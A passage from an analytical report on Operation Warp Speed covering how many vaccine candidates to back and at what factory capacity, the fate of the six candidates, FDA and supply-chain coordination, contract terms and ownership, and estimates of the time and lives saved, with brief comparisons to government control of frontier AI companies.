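Before OWS began, Athey and several colleagues urged the government in an op-ed to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccine candidates. The program chose six. In a later paper, Athey and colleagues explained the larger number by comparing portfolios of five and 15 candidates. Going from five to 15 raises the chance of at least one success from 70.8 to 85.8 percent and the expected cost from $53.2 billion to $177 billion. The extra $123.8 billion is worth paying if a three-month acceleration is worth at least $825 billion, and they put its value at $1.6 trillion.

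That figure comes from their estimates for the whole world. With the American estimate of $390 billion, the extra 15 points are worth about $58 billion, less than half their cost. The case for 15 full-size factories therefore depends on counting benefits abroad. This isn't unreasonable, since a factory that has finished supplying Americans can supply other countries, but American taxpayers would have paid for it.

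Ahuja and colleagues reached an even higher number, 27 candidates, while counting only American benefits. Their program could afford so many because it built smaller factories. It would have installed capacity for 462 million courses a month, or about 17 million per candidate, compared with 83 million per candidate in the 15-candidate example. They expected only 98 million of the 462 million to be for vaccines that worked.

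The number of candidates alone is therefore a poor measure of ambition. OWS could have come closer to the economists' advice by building more capacity for the six candidates it had. D'Souza and colleagues put the ideal capacity at about twice what the program installed.

### What happened to the six

Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines became the main ones in the United States. The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's on 27 February 2021. In April, federal agencies recommended pausing its use while they reviewed six cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot, GAO reported. The FDA revoked the authorization in 2023 at the company's request, after the government's last doses had expired and there was no demand for more, according to the agency's *Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine*.

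Novavax reached the market much later than the other three, when vaccine supply already exceeded demand. Its chief executive said that COVAX, the international program supplying poorer countries, had backed out of an order for 350 million doses (Fortune, 2022).

AstraZeneca's vaccine won approval in Europe but never in the United States, which had ordered 300 million doses. The company decided in November 2022 to withdraw its American application because demand was low, according to *Sanofi, GSK Secure European COVID-19 Booster Approval, AstraZeneca Withdraws U.S. Application* (Slater, 2022).

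Sanofi and GSK's vaccine was the last to arrive. It received a European license on 10 November 2022 (*VidPrevtyn Beta*, a record from HPRA, Ireland's medicines regulator), after the companies had redesigned it around the Beta variant. The European Commission withdrew the license in March 2024 at Sanofi's request (European Medicines Agency, *VidPrevtyn Beta*, 2024).

The AstraZeneca and Sanofi vaccines, which never won American authorization, accounted for $3.27 billion of the roughly $18.2 billion in contracts by March 2021, or 18 percent. Adding Novavax brings the share to 27 percent. These are contract values, so the government may have paid less. The three companies had received a much larger share of the first orders, $4.6 billion of $8.75 billion, or more than half. Their share fell because the government later bought more from the companies that had succeeded. HHS also spent $38 million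 outside the program on a Merck candidate that the company abandoned in January 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Five of the six candidates won authorization in the United States or Europe, not counting Sanofi's redesigned vaccine. Under the model's odds, five or more successes would happen only about 2 percent of the time, even if all six had been in phase 3. The odds were probably too pessimistic, a possibility Athey and colleagues accept. They also suggest that officials may have had better information than outsiders, which is hard to check because the administration never published the full list of about 100 candidates it started from (WGCU, 2021). Better odds would weaken the case for a long list of candidates but strengthen the case for building large factories early, since less capacity would go to waste.

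A factory can also fail when the vaccine works. Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, made both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at one plant in Baltimore, and an ingredient of the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated bulk supplies of Johnson & Johnson's. The FDA shut the plant in April 2021, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*. A staff report for the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis blamed Emergent's poor quality control for the destruction of nearly 400 million doses, a figure the company disputes. The subcommittee's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the total to 525 million after inspectors rejected more doses. Emergent had received $330 million of public money before the government ended its contract, according to AP's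 *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*. The staff report attributed the contamination partly to inexperienced workers and high turnover, which are likely problems for any plant that has to expand quickly.

### The bet the program left out

The program spread its risk across vaccine technologies, but all six candidates targeted the spike protein. If the virus changed that protein enough, every vaccine would lose some of its effect. D'Souza and colleagues write that officials knew mutations could cause new waves of deaths but chose not to pursue variant-resistant vaccines. One option was a vaccine with a second target on the virus, which would have had to change both to escape.

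D'Souza and colleagues cautiously defend the decision, arguing that a more ambitious goal could have delayed the first doses and that an early vaccine was very valuable even if imperfect. Their evidence is indirect and comes from simulations of smaller doses, which stretch a limited supply but protect each person less. In the baseline simulation that Athey and colleagues describe, half doses that were 80 percent as effective as full ones prevented a third more deaths, because more people got vaccinated sooner. Half and full doses did equally well only when a half dose was 40 percent as effective.

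The simulations support choosing a quick, imperfect vaccine over a slow, better one. But OWS could have pursued both by adding a variant-resistant candidate to the six it already had. This would have delayed the first doses only if it took trial sites, factory space or staff from the leading candidates. That could have happened, since factory space and trained staff were scarce in 2020. But the argument for backing long shots, which had brought mRNA into the program, also applied to a variant-resistant vaccine.

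## Coordinating regulators and suppliers

Vaccine makers in 2020 also needed things that money alone could not get them quickly. They needed to know what evidence the FDA would accept, and they needed reactor bags, chemicals and skilled technicians that every other vaccine maker wanted at the same time. Sometimes OWS officials removed a delay that the government was causing, such as a slow contract or visa. At other times they supplied something that a company could not have arranged alone, such as first place in a supplier's queue. Anyone copying the program has to tell these two kinds of help apart, because a government can only remove delays that it causes.

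### How the FDA saved time

Before testing a vaccine in people, a company sends the FDA evidence that the trial will be reasonably safe, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company often consults the agency again between trial phases. It can lose months if it has to wait for answers or misjudges what the agency wants.

The FDA set out its expectations early, in *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), issued on 30 June without first asking for public comments. D'Souza and colleagues describe one case in which the agency went from a letter to published guidance in two weeks, which typically takes a year. But the June document reflected advice the agency had already been giving companies for several months, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA issues guidance for developers of COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (2020). Pfizer and Moderna were four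 weeks from starting phase 3 when it came out, so the private advice probably saved them more time than the publication did.

The guidance also gave every company the same target. *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials* (Mezher, 2020) reports that a vaccine had to be at least 50 percent effective in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the statistical margin of error above 30 percent. In a trial with two equal groups, 100 cases on placebo and 50 among the vaccinated would give an estimate of 50 percent and a usual margin of about 30 to 64 percent, so a vaccine right at the threshold needs roughly 150 cases to pass. A vaccine that prevents 95 percent of cases would pass with only 20 cases, 19 of them on placebo. The common target therefore let very effective vaccines qualify quickly, and it made the candidates easier to compare.

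Setting a minimum of 50 percent effectiveness in advance seemed to be a precedent, according to the Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*, and the FDA later dropped it. The bar wasn't especially low, since flu vaccines had ranged from 10 to 60 percent effective between 2004 and 2018, according to FDAnews' *FDA Outlines Required COVID-19 Vaccine Data in New Guidance*.

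The FDA also let companies use what they already knew about a vaccine technology. One company told GAO that more than ten earlier animal studies of its technology's toxicity had raised no safety concerns, so it ran no separate toxicity studies before proceeding. Every company still tested whether its COVID-19 vaccine produced an immune response in animals and protected them from infection or disease. Some of these studies were still going on in January 2021, after vaccinations had begun.

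It is less clear how much credit the agency deserves for the overlapping trials. FDA officials told GAO trial phases may overlap in any case. HHS said the overlap could save months, but the companies needed someone to share the financial risk more than they needed permission.

The best-known figure for the FDA's speed is also doubtful. The Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) credits the agency with reviewing phase 2 results in about three weeks, when a backlog can normally delay a product by up to six months. GAO instead reports that one company studied its own data that much faster, and this account is probably more reliable because GAO interviewed the company. The company also told GAO that it would normally have met the FDA before moving on, so the agency may deserve some of the credit. The FDA did help by moving staff to assess trial data as they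 arrived and by giving companies immediate feedback.

### What the FDA did not cut

The FDA kept the large phase 3 trials. It wanted safety data on at least 3,000 people vaccinated with the intended dose, and the trials enrolled many more. For the time being, it also ruled out accelerated approval, which can let a company rely on a substitute measure, such as antibody levels, instead of showing that its product prevents disease.

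Safety follow-up before the first public use was shorter than usual. A license application typically covers at least six months after the last dose for everyone in the study, but the FDA authorized the first two vaccines after a median of two months of follow-up. The agency told GAO that most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination, and the companies kept monitoring their volunteers after authorization.

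Critics had a better case on openness. GAO found in November 2020 that the FDA had not always clearly explained why it authorized COVID-19 treatments for emergency use. The agency replied that it would publish its scientific reviews for all such products, including vaccines, with some redactions, according to FDAnews' *GAO Critiques Transparency of FDA's Emergency Use Authorizations*.

### Finding supplies, builders and staff

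Paul Mango, HHS's liaison to the program, thought manufacturing was harder than the science. In an interview for Blair's *How Operation Warp Speed Got Vaccines Out in Less Than a Year* (2022), he said that the country had no spare vaccine capacity in the spring of 2020 and that the program had to expand or build 27 facilities. Materials were also short. Representatives of one plant told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, suppliers had shipped within a week.

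The government's strongest tool was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it put some orders ahead of others. *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) describes the two priority ratings an agency can give a contract, DO for orders critical to national defense and DX for the most urgent, such as those for the B-2 bomber. The vaccine contracts received a DO rating. A company with a rated contract must pass the rating on to its suppliers, who must pass it on to theirs.

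A supplier must put rated orders ahead of ordinary ones and can't charge more for them. It must accept them up to the amount it sold in the past two years. Refusing can lead to fines or jail, but the law protects a supplier from lawsuits if a rated order forces it to break another contract. The Department of Defense places about 300,000 rated orders a year, but many health officials and drug companies barely knew the system existed. GAO reported that federal officials had put ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020.

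A rating changes who gets scarce materials first but doesn't increase the supply, so officials also paid some suppliers to expand. In October 2020 they gave Cytiva, a major supplier of vaccine-making materials and equipment, $32 million to increase its capacity. Bown thinks this was probably too little. The ban on higher prices may have made the shortages worse, because suppliers had less reason to invest in new production lines.

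The government also lent people and expertise. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised the addition of two production suites at one plant and seven agreements to expand capacity at other companies, including makers of glass vials. The State Department sped up visas for the engineers and technicians who install and certify equipment made abroad. The Department of Defense lent 16 quality-control staff to two plants until the plants could hire their own.

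OWS also created a product coordination team for each vaccine and treatment, according to the Institute for Progress. Each team had a leader and specialists from industry and government, and worked with the manufacturer from development through distribution. Every federal agency except the FDA had to inform the team leader before contacting the manufacturer, which spared the manufacturer from dealing with several agencies separately. Officials from the Army, HHS's emergency-medicines agency and the National Institutes of Health worked inside the plants and reported problems to the teams.

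The exception for the FDA helped keep the regulator independent, but Bown points out a possible drawback. Officials would ideally have sent scarce materials to the vaccines most likely to succeed, but the agency judging the trial evidence had no part in those decisions.

### Contracts in three weeks

Federal purchasing normally follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of rules. Some agencies also have Other Transaction Authority, which lets them sign more flexible contracts that are exempt from many of those rules. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $8.8 billion of Operation Warp Speed's roughly $13 billion through these agreements, according to GAO.

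American Affairs reports that OWS could sign contracts in three weeks that would normally have taken six months. Michael Callahan, an infectious disease doctor who advised Kadlec during the pandemic, told the magazine that promising biotech companies had gone bankrupt while trying to sign ordinary federal contracts. HHS also had too few contracting staff, and Mango says the Department of Defense filled the gap.

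Signing a contract five months sooner doesn't necessarily bring a vaccine five months sooner, because a company that can fund its own work, as Pfizer could, will keep going during negotiations. Faster contracting probably saved Moderna more time, since it depended on federal money.

The flexible agreements also gave the public less information and taxpayers fewer of the usual protections, possibly including rights over inventions made with public money. American Affairs defends this tradeoff by pointing to the European Commission, which haggled for months to get slightly cheaper vaccines and at first received very few doses. Slow contracting may have reduced Europe's early supply, but it doesn't seem to have held back European factories for long, since by Bown's figures they had overtaken American plants in total output by May 2021.

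### Removing delays and adding help

The table sorts the main measures by whether they removed a delay the government was causing or added something companies could not arrange alone.

| Measure | What it did for companies | Type of help |
|---|---|---|
| Early FDA guidance and quick feedback | Told them sooner what evidence they needed | Removed a delay |
| Emergency use authorization | Allowed vaccinations before a full license | Removed a delay |
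| Other transaction agreements | Cut the time needed to sign contracts | Removed a delay |
| Faster visas and customs clearance | Brought in foreign engineers and equipment sooner | Removed a delay |
| Overlapping trials and animal studies | Cut the waiting between steps, with public money covering much of the risk | Mostly added help |
| Priority ratings | Put their orders first | Added help |
| Army Corps supervision and quality-control staff | Supplied scarce expertise and labor | Added help |
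| Product coordination teams | Gave them one main contact and help with shortages | Both |

Pfizer's experience suggests that priority ratings and quick FDA advice sped up different things. In July 2020 Pfizer refused both a priority rating and federal development money. In December its chief executive said the company was running into critical supply limits and asked for help under the Defense Production Act. Pfizer received a new contract with a rating on 22 December, 11 days after the FDA authorized its vaccine. The company's own rating therefore can't have helped it win authorization first, although it could have helped with later doses. Pfizer had access to the FDA's quick advice throughout.

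Pfizer may also have needed the rating because its competitors already had one, and Bown suggests that their priority access could have caused some of Pfizer's shortages. Matthew Hepburn, who led vaccine development for the Department of Defense, told American Affairs that each company knew its own supply chain but none knew the total. Officials spent the summer of 2020 mapping the whole system, which no single company could have done.

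Removing government delays costs little and takes nothing from anyone else, but it can't save more time than those delays were adding. For AI companies, its value would depend on how long officials hold them up, for example by reviewing models before release. Additional government help can save more time, though a priority rating does so partly by making other customers wait.

### Who lost their place in the queue

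The ratings most clearly harmed people with thyroid eye disease, which can cause double vision and bulging eyes. Rated orders from Moderna and Johnson & Johnson forced Catalent, the contract manufacturer filling their vials, to cancel production slots for Tepezza, the only drug the FDA had approved for the disease. About 2,000 patients may have gone without it for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One Minnesota patient had taken six of her eight doses when the supply ran out, and by the end of March her vision was starting to blur again.

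Terry Smith, who helped develop Tepezza, called the disruption far from ideal but understandable in a pandemic. Eyewire reported that it ended in April 2021, after the FDA allowed Horizon, which sells the drug, to produce more vials in each manufacturing slot. An earlier approval might have spared some patients the wait. Bown writes that nobody knows how many other contracts suppliers broke. OWS officials tried to protect flu vaccine production. In *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, Robertson and Wu (2023) advise future programs to use the law sparingly.

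Foreign vaccine makers complained too. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine, accused the United States of an "export embargo" on supplies, and President Macron of France made a similar charge. Bown argues that there was no ban, and that foreign producers could use the ratings to blame the United States for a worldwide shortage. The Serum Institute still produced 40 percent more doses in 2021 than all American plants combined.

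Bown accepts part of the complaint. American officials knew little about what foreign plants needed, so they almost certainly did not allocate scarce materials in the way that was best for the world. The government also kept ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi until June 2021, although the FDA had authorized none of their vaccines. American officials had begun working with Europe and India that spring to send some supplies abroad.

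### Why the exceptions faded

Most of these arrangements did not last. D'Souza and colleagues write that the operation soon returned to ordinary bureaucracy and struggled to coordinate vaccines against new variants. The Institute for Progress reports that during this later work, US Customs held up one research group's monkeys and delayed the start of its animal trial. In 2020, OWS officials had worked with Customs to speed vaccine equipment into the country.

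D'Souza and colleagues reply that such a program is possible partly because its exceptions are temporary. Agency heads and managers tolerate outsiders overriding their procedures because they expect it to end. Keeping the arrangements would take permanent institutions, which might become as slow as the ones they replaced. Robertson and Wu are more hopeful and argue that OWS proved federal agencies can coordinate better than they usually do. Both may be right, but a program that needs several years of fast decisions can't rely on the goodwill an emergency creates.

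## What the government controlled and what the firms kept

Federal officials worked inside the vaccine companies' plants and sped up deliveries of their supplies, but the government never bought any of the companies. Whether Operation Warp Speed offers an alternative to nationalization depends on what ownership would have added. An owner can collect the profits, run the plants, use the inventions, set the price, choose the product and pick the customers. In 2020 the government held some of these powers and left others with the companies, and the split varied by company.

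### Why the planners dropped a federal project

Adam Boehler recalled in *A founding member of Operation Warp Speed's advice to the Biden administration* (Washington Examiner, 2021) that some of the planners first thought of the program as a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines, which implied federal control from end to end. He wrote that they dropped the idea when they realized that the leading drugmakers could create vaccines faster than any federal agency.

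The idea can't have lasted long, because *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine* (Jacobs and Armstrong, 2020) reported on 30 April 2020, two weeks before the launch, that a "Manhattan Project-style effort" would bring private drug companies together with government agencies. The Manhattan Project also used private companies, so the label fit either plan.

Boehler runs a healthcare investment firm and may have been inclined to favor the private sector. But Alex Azar, health secretary at the time, gives a similar reason in Statecraft's *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*. He says health officials don't know drug companies' manufacturing processes or understand their internal incentives.

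Azar also thought the government had started with too little control. HHS's emergency-medicines agency had given a drug company a half-billion-dollar grant with no terms on price, quantity or delivery dates. (Azar doesn't name the company, but that spring's awards to Johnson & Johnson and Moderna were about that size.) Azar says this grant led him and Kadlec toward Operation Warp Speed, which relied on purchase contracts with terms the government could enforce.

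### Who held what in 2020

The companies' shareholders kept all of their shares, and the government got no seats on their boards.

The plants also stayed in private hands, though often not those of the vaccine companies. According to GAO, the companies other than Pfizer relied on contract manufacturers such as Lonza and Emergent for the bulk vaccine. The government paid for much of the new capacity and wanted a say in its use. In June 2020, HHS planned to use it for whichever vaccine succeeded, regardless of developer, if technically possible. By March 2021 Merck, which had abandoned its own candidate, was preparing to make Johnson & Johnson's. Pfizer avoided any such claim on its factories. Its July contract, in the Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020), ruled out government equipment and government money for equipment.

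The companies kept most of the patents and know-how. Defense officials told GAO that the government did not own the patents the companies had identified as essential, but GAO did not check this. Moderna's case is the most debatable. The company listed seven patents for its vaccine, none of which named a government inventor. But the Pentagon's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology, and government scientists had contributed to the vaccine. The National Institutes of Health claimed joint ownership of the vaccine, according to Axios' *Federal government weakened its march-in rights for coronavirus drugs* (2020).

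Every company except Pfizer accepted a clause that let another manufacturer take over its vaccine if the company abandoned it or went bankrupt. The new manufacturer would have received a license that included the formula and the know-how. The clause did not apply if the company merely had production problems, if the government wanted a second manufacturer to increase supply, or if the company sharply raised its price. Under the production contracts, officials generally received batch records and quality data, which were enough to oversee production but not to copy the vaccine.

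Pfizer kept even more, owning all the inventions and data, and it could keep its own inventions as trade secrets. The government could use the data only to carry out the agreement and arrange vaccinations. An HHS spokesperson defended these terms in NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections* by pointing out that the government had not funded the inventions. James Love, director of the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), found it odd that the contract gave Pfizer ownership of any new inventions when both sides expected none.

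The government agreed on the price of the doses it ordered but did not limit later prices. Defense officials told GAO that competition between several vaccines would make price gouging unlikely. By 2023 the American market had mostly narrowed to Pfizer and Moderna. They raised their prices to about $80 a dose for federal agencies and about $120 for private insurers, as Amy Kapczynski, Reshma Ramachandran and Christopher Morten report in Boston Review. The government had paid $20 to $25 a dose during the pandemic.

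Officials chose which vaccines to back and could stop paying for one that disappointed them. They had much less say in how Pfizer ran its project. HHS's plan called for federal oversight of trial protocols, but Pfizer had to give the government only a synopsis of its main trial plan and regular progress reports. The government could not order Pfizer to stop work unless a law, regulation or court order required it. Pfizer was also not liable for late doses if the cause was outside its control.

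The government had the most control over who got the doses. It bought them and divided them among 64 states, territories and cities, mostly by adult population. The states then decided who went first, and federal recommendations did not bind them. But Pfizer's contract barred the government from reselling the doses or using them outside the United States.

### From customer to owner

The table shows a scale of state involvement from ordinary customer to full owner.

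| Position | What the state can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Whether to buy a finished product at the price on offer | Federal purchases of COVID-19 vaccines at 2023 prices |
| Advance buyer | The quantity, price and standard for a product that isn't ready | Pfizer's contract of July 2020 |
| Buyer with priority orders | Whose orders suppliers must fill first | The other five vaccine makers, and Pfizer from December 2020 |
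| Minority shareholder | How to cast its votes, sometimes with a veto | Recent federal stakes in private companies |
| Owner of a plant that a contractor runs | What the plant makes and who runs it | Many US national laboratories |
| State enterprise | Everything an owner can decide | Sinopharm, a Chinese vaccine maker |

Operation Warp Speed never went past the third row of the table. *Intellectual property and technology transfer for COVID-19 vaccines* (2023), a study by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, also classes the program as private companies with government subsidy. It treats state-owned and state-sponsored developers separately, such as Sinopharm and Russia's Gamaleya center, which developed Sputnik V.

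The scale measures ownership better than it measures control. Slaoui said of Moderna in late 2020, "We held Moderna by the hand on a daily basis." Few minority shareholders get that close to a company. The government can also use a priority rating to make a supplier delay other customers' orders, which a shareholder can't do.

But economists often define ownership as the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open, and a government can't easily get that right from a contract. The license clause, for example, did not cover a price rise or a shortage of a successful vaccine. As owner, the government could have dealt with either, even if it had not foreseen it.

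In those cases, the government still had some of an owner's powers by law, but it left the broadest ones mostly unused. Defense officials told GAO that they could use the Defense Production Act to increase supply. David Kessler, the Biden administration's chief science officer for COVID-19, later acknowledged that the law gave officials strong authority, including over which companies worked together and where doses went.

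### Soft nationalization

Some AI governance researchers expect the American government to take control of frontier AI gradually, without buying the companies, and call this soft nationalization. In their account, officials would start with mild measures and add stronger ones as national security concerns grew. They might place liaison officers inside the labs, require security clearances for researchers, restrict who can buy a model, or require approval before a large training run. Officials could also appoint board members or buy shares. Full ownership would be a last resort, partly because the parent companies of some labs are among the largest in the world.

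Operation Warp Speed used a few measures similar to those of soft nationalization. Its officials in vaccine plants, for example, did some of what a liaison officer in an AI lab would do. But the vaccine companies accepted these terms in exchange for money, orders or help, and they could refuse them, as Pfizer did with most. Soft nationalization would depend much more on requirements that a company can't refuse.

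OWS was meant to deliver a particular product quickly, and most of its special arrangements ended within a year or so. Soft nationalization is meant to protect national security, and government control would tend to tighten over time. Some of its measures, such as caps on computing power, would slow AI companies down, while others, such as joint research, might speed them up.

The term is also rather loose, because the proposed list includes ordinary government contracts and the kinds of licensing and inspection that many industries already face. A company could be subject to several of these measures and still make nearly all of its own decisions.

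### Two verdicts on the same contracts

Industrial policy is a government's deliberate attempt to shape an industry to serve public aims. In American Affairs, David Adler calls the program a triumph of industrial policy and a model for others. He thinks the contracts gave the government real control. Hepburn, the program's vaccine development lead, told Adler that officials made sure the big drug companies conformed and could enforce the companies' obligations. Adler contrasts this with the public-private partnerships of the Clinton and Bush years, often organized by outside consultants. The program also had no share price or short-term profits to protect, so its leaders could concentrate on speed.

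Kapczynski, Ramachandran and Morten agree that the vaccines were a great scientific and public health success, and that the government led the effort. They still call the program a cautionary tale, because the public kept so little of what it paid for. Federal money and federal scientists had supported the underlying discoveries since the 1980s. During the pandemic the government paid almost all the costs of Moderna's clinical development and much of its early manufacturing. It then bought the doses for far more than they cost to make, which independent experts put at under $3 each.

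Critics argue that the government could have asked for much more in return, including lasting limits on prices, data for public researchers and help for manufacturers abroad. A vaccine center in South Africa backed by the World Health Organization had to try to reverse engineer Moderna's vaccine because the manufacturing data were secret. The critics cite a study estimating that equal access to vaccines could have prevented around half of the Covid deaths in Sri Lanka, El Salvador and Mexico before October 2021. They also wanted the government to build its own research and manufacturing capacity. Congress set aside money for a public production facility, but nobody built it.

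Their case is strongest for Moderna. Pfizer took no American development money, although the German government gave its partner BioNTech $445 million. Their claim that the program sidestepped the Bayh-Dole Act, which gives the public rights in federally funded inventions, including march-in rights, also needs qualifying. KEI found that the 2020 agreements, including Johnson & Johnson's, generally rewrote these rights, typically dropping the duty to make a product available "on reasonable terms." But Moderna's development deal was a standard contract, according to KEI's *COVID 19 Contracts Executed by the U.S. Government*, and Axios concluded that the government appeared to have kept full march-in rights. The advocacy group Public Citizen also argued in *Sharing the NIH-Moderna Vaccine Recipe* that the contract gave the government powerful rights.

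Those rights may not have been worth much, because officials told GAO they knew of no federally funded inventions that would come out of the program's contracts.

Adler and the critics mostly disagree about what the government should have been left with after the emergency. Most of the harms the critics describe fell on people abroad or came after the first American vaccinations, so they do little to weaken the claim that the program was fast. One of their arguments does concern speed, though, since private companies now employ most of the scientists and engineers with practical experience of mRNA, and a government with its own plant and staff might be able to start on the next vaccine sooner.

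### Would tougher terms have slowed the companies?

Tougher terms don't seem to have slowed Moderna. It accepted the license clause and federal officials in its plants, and it won authorization only a week after Pfizer. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca agreed to forgo direct profits from their vaccines and still took part. Regeneron accepted a price limit in a contract for COVID-19 antibodies. These cases are weak evidence, though, because Moderna badly needed the money, the two larger companies had income from other products, and Regeneron signed later, when there was less urgency.

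Pfizer never accepted the license clause, which is the best reason to expect trouble. It was paying for its own trials, so it would probably have finished them at about the same time even if the talks had collapsed. But the United States might have lost its place in line for the doses, which other governments also wanted.

Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, suggested that officials may have put obstacles in the company's way, or been slow to clear them, because it had refused federal funding, according to Citeline's *Pfizer’s Arms-Length Attitude Toward Operation Warp Speed*.

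Negotiating longer for a lower price on the first doses would not have been worth the delay. Adler cites an estimate that Europe, after months of negotiation, paid 24 percent less than the United States for Pfizer's vaccine. That discount would have saved about $470 million on the first American order. D'Souza and colleagues estimate that, for the whole program, each month of earlier capacity was worth $130 billion, or more than $4 billion a day. Even if Pfizer's order accounted for only a tenth of that, a delay of little more than a day would have wiped out the saving. HHS told NPR that getting enough doses quickly was the most critical factor in the negotiations.

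The critics' main demands were about later prices and shared data, which need not have taken months to negotiate. The Bayh-Dole terms were already standard text, so only changes to them needed negotiating. Companies might have resisted the standard terms, but those that depended on federal money had little room to refuse.

It also matters when a government makes its demands. A company that knows the terms before it invests can decide whether to accept them. If the government uses its legal powers to force down the price after the vaccine works, it creates the hold-up problem that advance commitments are meant to solve. Doing so would not have delayed the 2020 vaccines, but it might make companies slower to join the next program.

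Forcing companies to share their know-how in 2020 would have been risky. Defense officials told GAO that another manufacturer would need the right expertise and facilities, and that the time and cost of the transfer might outweigh the benefits. Buying more doses from a different company could be the better choice. Teaching a new manufacturer might also have taken technicians away from the plants already making the vaccine.

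The government got the most control over companies that needed its money. Frontier AI companies have other sources of money, so they would probably negotiate from a position closer to Pfizer's than to Moderna's. A government could place large orders with them and still get little say over their models, prices or research.

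## How much sooner vaccines came because of the program

The time Operation Warp Speed saved is the gap between the date a vaccine arrived and the date it would have arrived without the program. Americans got their first injections on 14 December 2020. The date without the program is a guess, so any figure for the time saved depends on assumptions about what Pfizer, Moderna and several governments would otherwise have done.

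Any estimate also depends on what would have happened without the program. The health agencies might have carried on as they had that spring, with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson keeping the awards they had already won. Or the federal government might have spent nothing on vaccines in 2020 and ordered no doses. OWS looks much more important in the second case, but that case is less likely, since officials had started awarding money in March.

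### Why "ten years to ten months" is the wrong comparison

Comparing 2020 with a typical vaccine's timeline doesn't show how much sooner vaccines came because of OWS. D'Souza and colleagues make this comparison when they credit OWS with cutting a ten-year process to ten months. So does Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief adviser, who told NPR that it finished in six months tasks that normally take seven years (Michigan Public, 2021). Americans without OWS would not have waited until about 2027 or 2030, as these comparisons would imply, because Britain, which the program did not cover, began vaccinating a week before the United States, according to the White House's *Operation Warp Speed Delivers Best Early Vaccination Rate of the G20*. Russia and China also developed state-made vaccines.

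Part of the ten months had passed before the program existed. GAO reported that the first clinical trials had begun by the end of March 2020, about six weeks before the program was announced.

The companies also started with a technology that was nearly ready. D'Souza and colleagues estimate that just before the pandemic, mRNA vaccines were at about 6 or 7 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic research) to 9 (a product in use). They concede that OWS could not have kept to its schedule without the previous decade of public research on coronaviruses and mRNA.

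Ten years is a poor baseline for a vaccine that adapts existing work. During the Second World War, a commission developed the first licensed American flu vaccine in less than two years because scientists had been doing the groundwork since the 1930s. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on a post from the blog Maximum Progress points to the 1957 flu pandemic, when manufacturers delivered 40 million doses within about six months of a virus sample reaching the United States. Those manufacturers already knew how to make flu vaccine, but Pfizer and Moderna also knew a good deal about mRNA.

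High infection rates shortened the trials. A phase 3 trial has to wait until enough volunteers have fallen ill, so its length depends on how fast the virus is spreading. For example, if 15,000 people receive a placebo and the researchers need 150 cases among them, the trial takes one month when 1 percent fall ill each month and four months when 0.25 percent do. Ahuja and colleagues list the infection rate among the things a vaccine company can't control, and note that infections in many rich countries were at a record high by December 2020.

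Private and foreign money also paid for much of the work on the first authorized vaccine. Pfizer funded its own trials, and the German government supported Pfizer's partner, BioNTech.

### What the estimates of lives and dollars measure

Most published figures for the program's success estimate the value of the vaccines, or of having them a month sooner. Even exact values for both wouldn't be enough to calculate how many months OWS saved.

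D'Souza and colleagues begin with an estimate that vaccination averted 235,000 deaths in its first ten months, from December 2020 to September 2021. The figure comes from *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons* (Steele, Couture and colleagues, 2022), which combined the number of vaccinated adults in each state and age group with the monthly risk of infection to model how many more people would have died if nobody had been vaccinated. The plausible range was 175,000 to 305,000 deaths averted, about two-thirds of them among people aged 65 or older.

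D'Souza and colleagues value those lives at $2.7 trillion, using the government's figure of $11.3 million per life. That is a fair estimate of what the vaccines were worth, but crediting OWS with all of it assumes that no American could have had a vaccine before October 2021 without the program.

Other estimates of lives saved vary widely. *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns* puts the number at about 241,000 by the end of June 2021, slightly more than Steele and colleagues' estimate, which covers three more months. One reason is that the paper includes a wave of infections that vaccination prevented in April 2021, while Steele and colleagues count only people protected by their own vaccination. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, estimated 2.3 million lives saved by March 2022.

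At the other extreme, *The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19* (Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that vaccines and treatments together saved 99,873 American lives in the year from April 2021. It compares the 514,122 excess deaths (deaths above the usual number for the season) that occurred with the 613,995 that would have occurred if the monthly average from the second half of 2020 had continued for a year. The estimate is lower partly because it reflects changes in behavior. Once people had vaccines they went out more, which spread the virus and reduced the number of lives saved.

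Philipson and colleagues value the years of life saved at $371.6 billion. They add $933.1 billion of extra economic output, which they estimate using the same comparison with late 2020. The output figure is probably too high, because the two periods are on average a year apart and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would explain about $370 billion of the difference.

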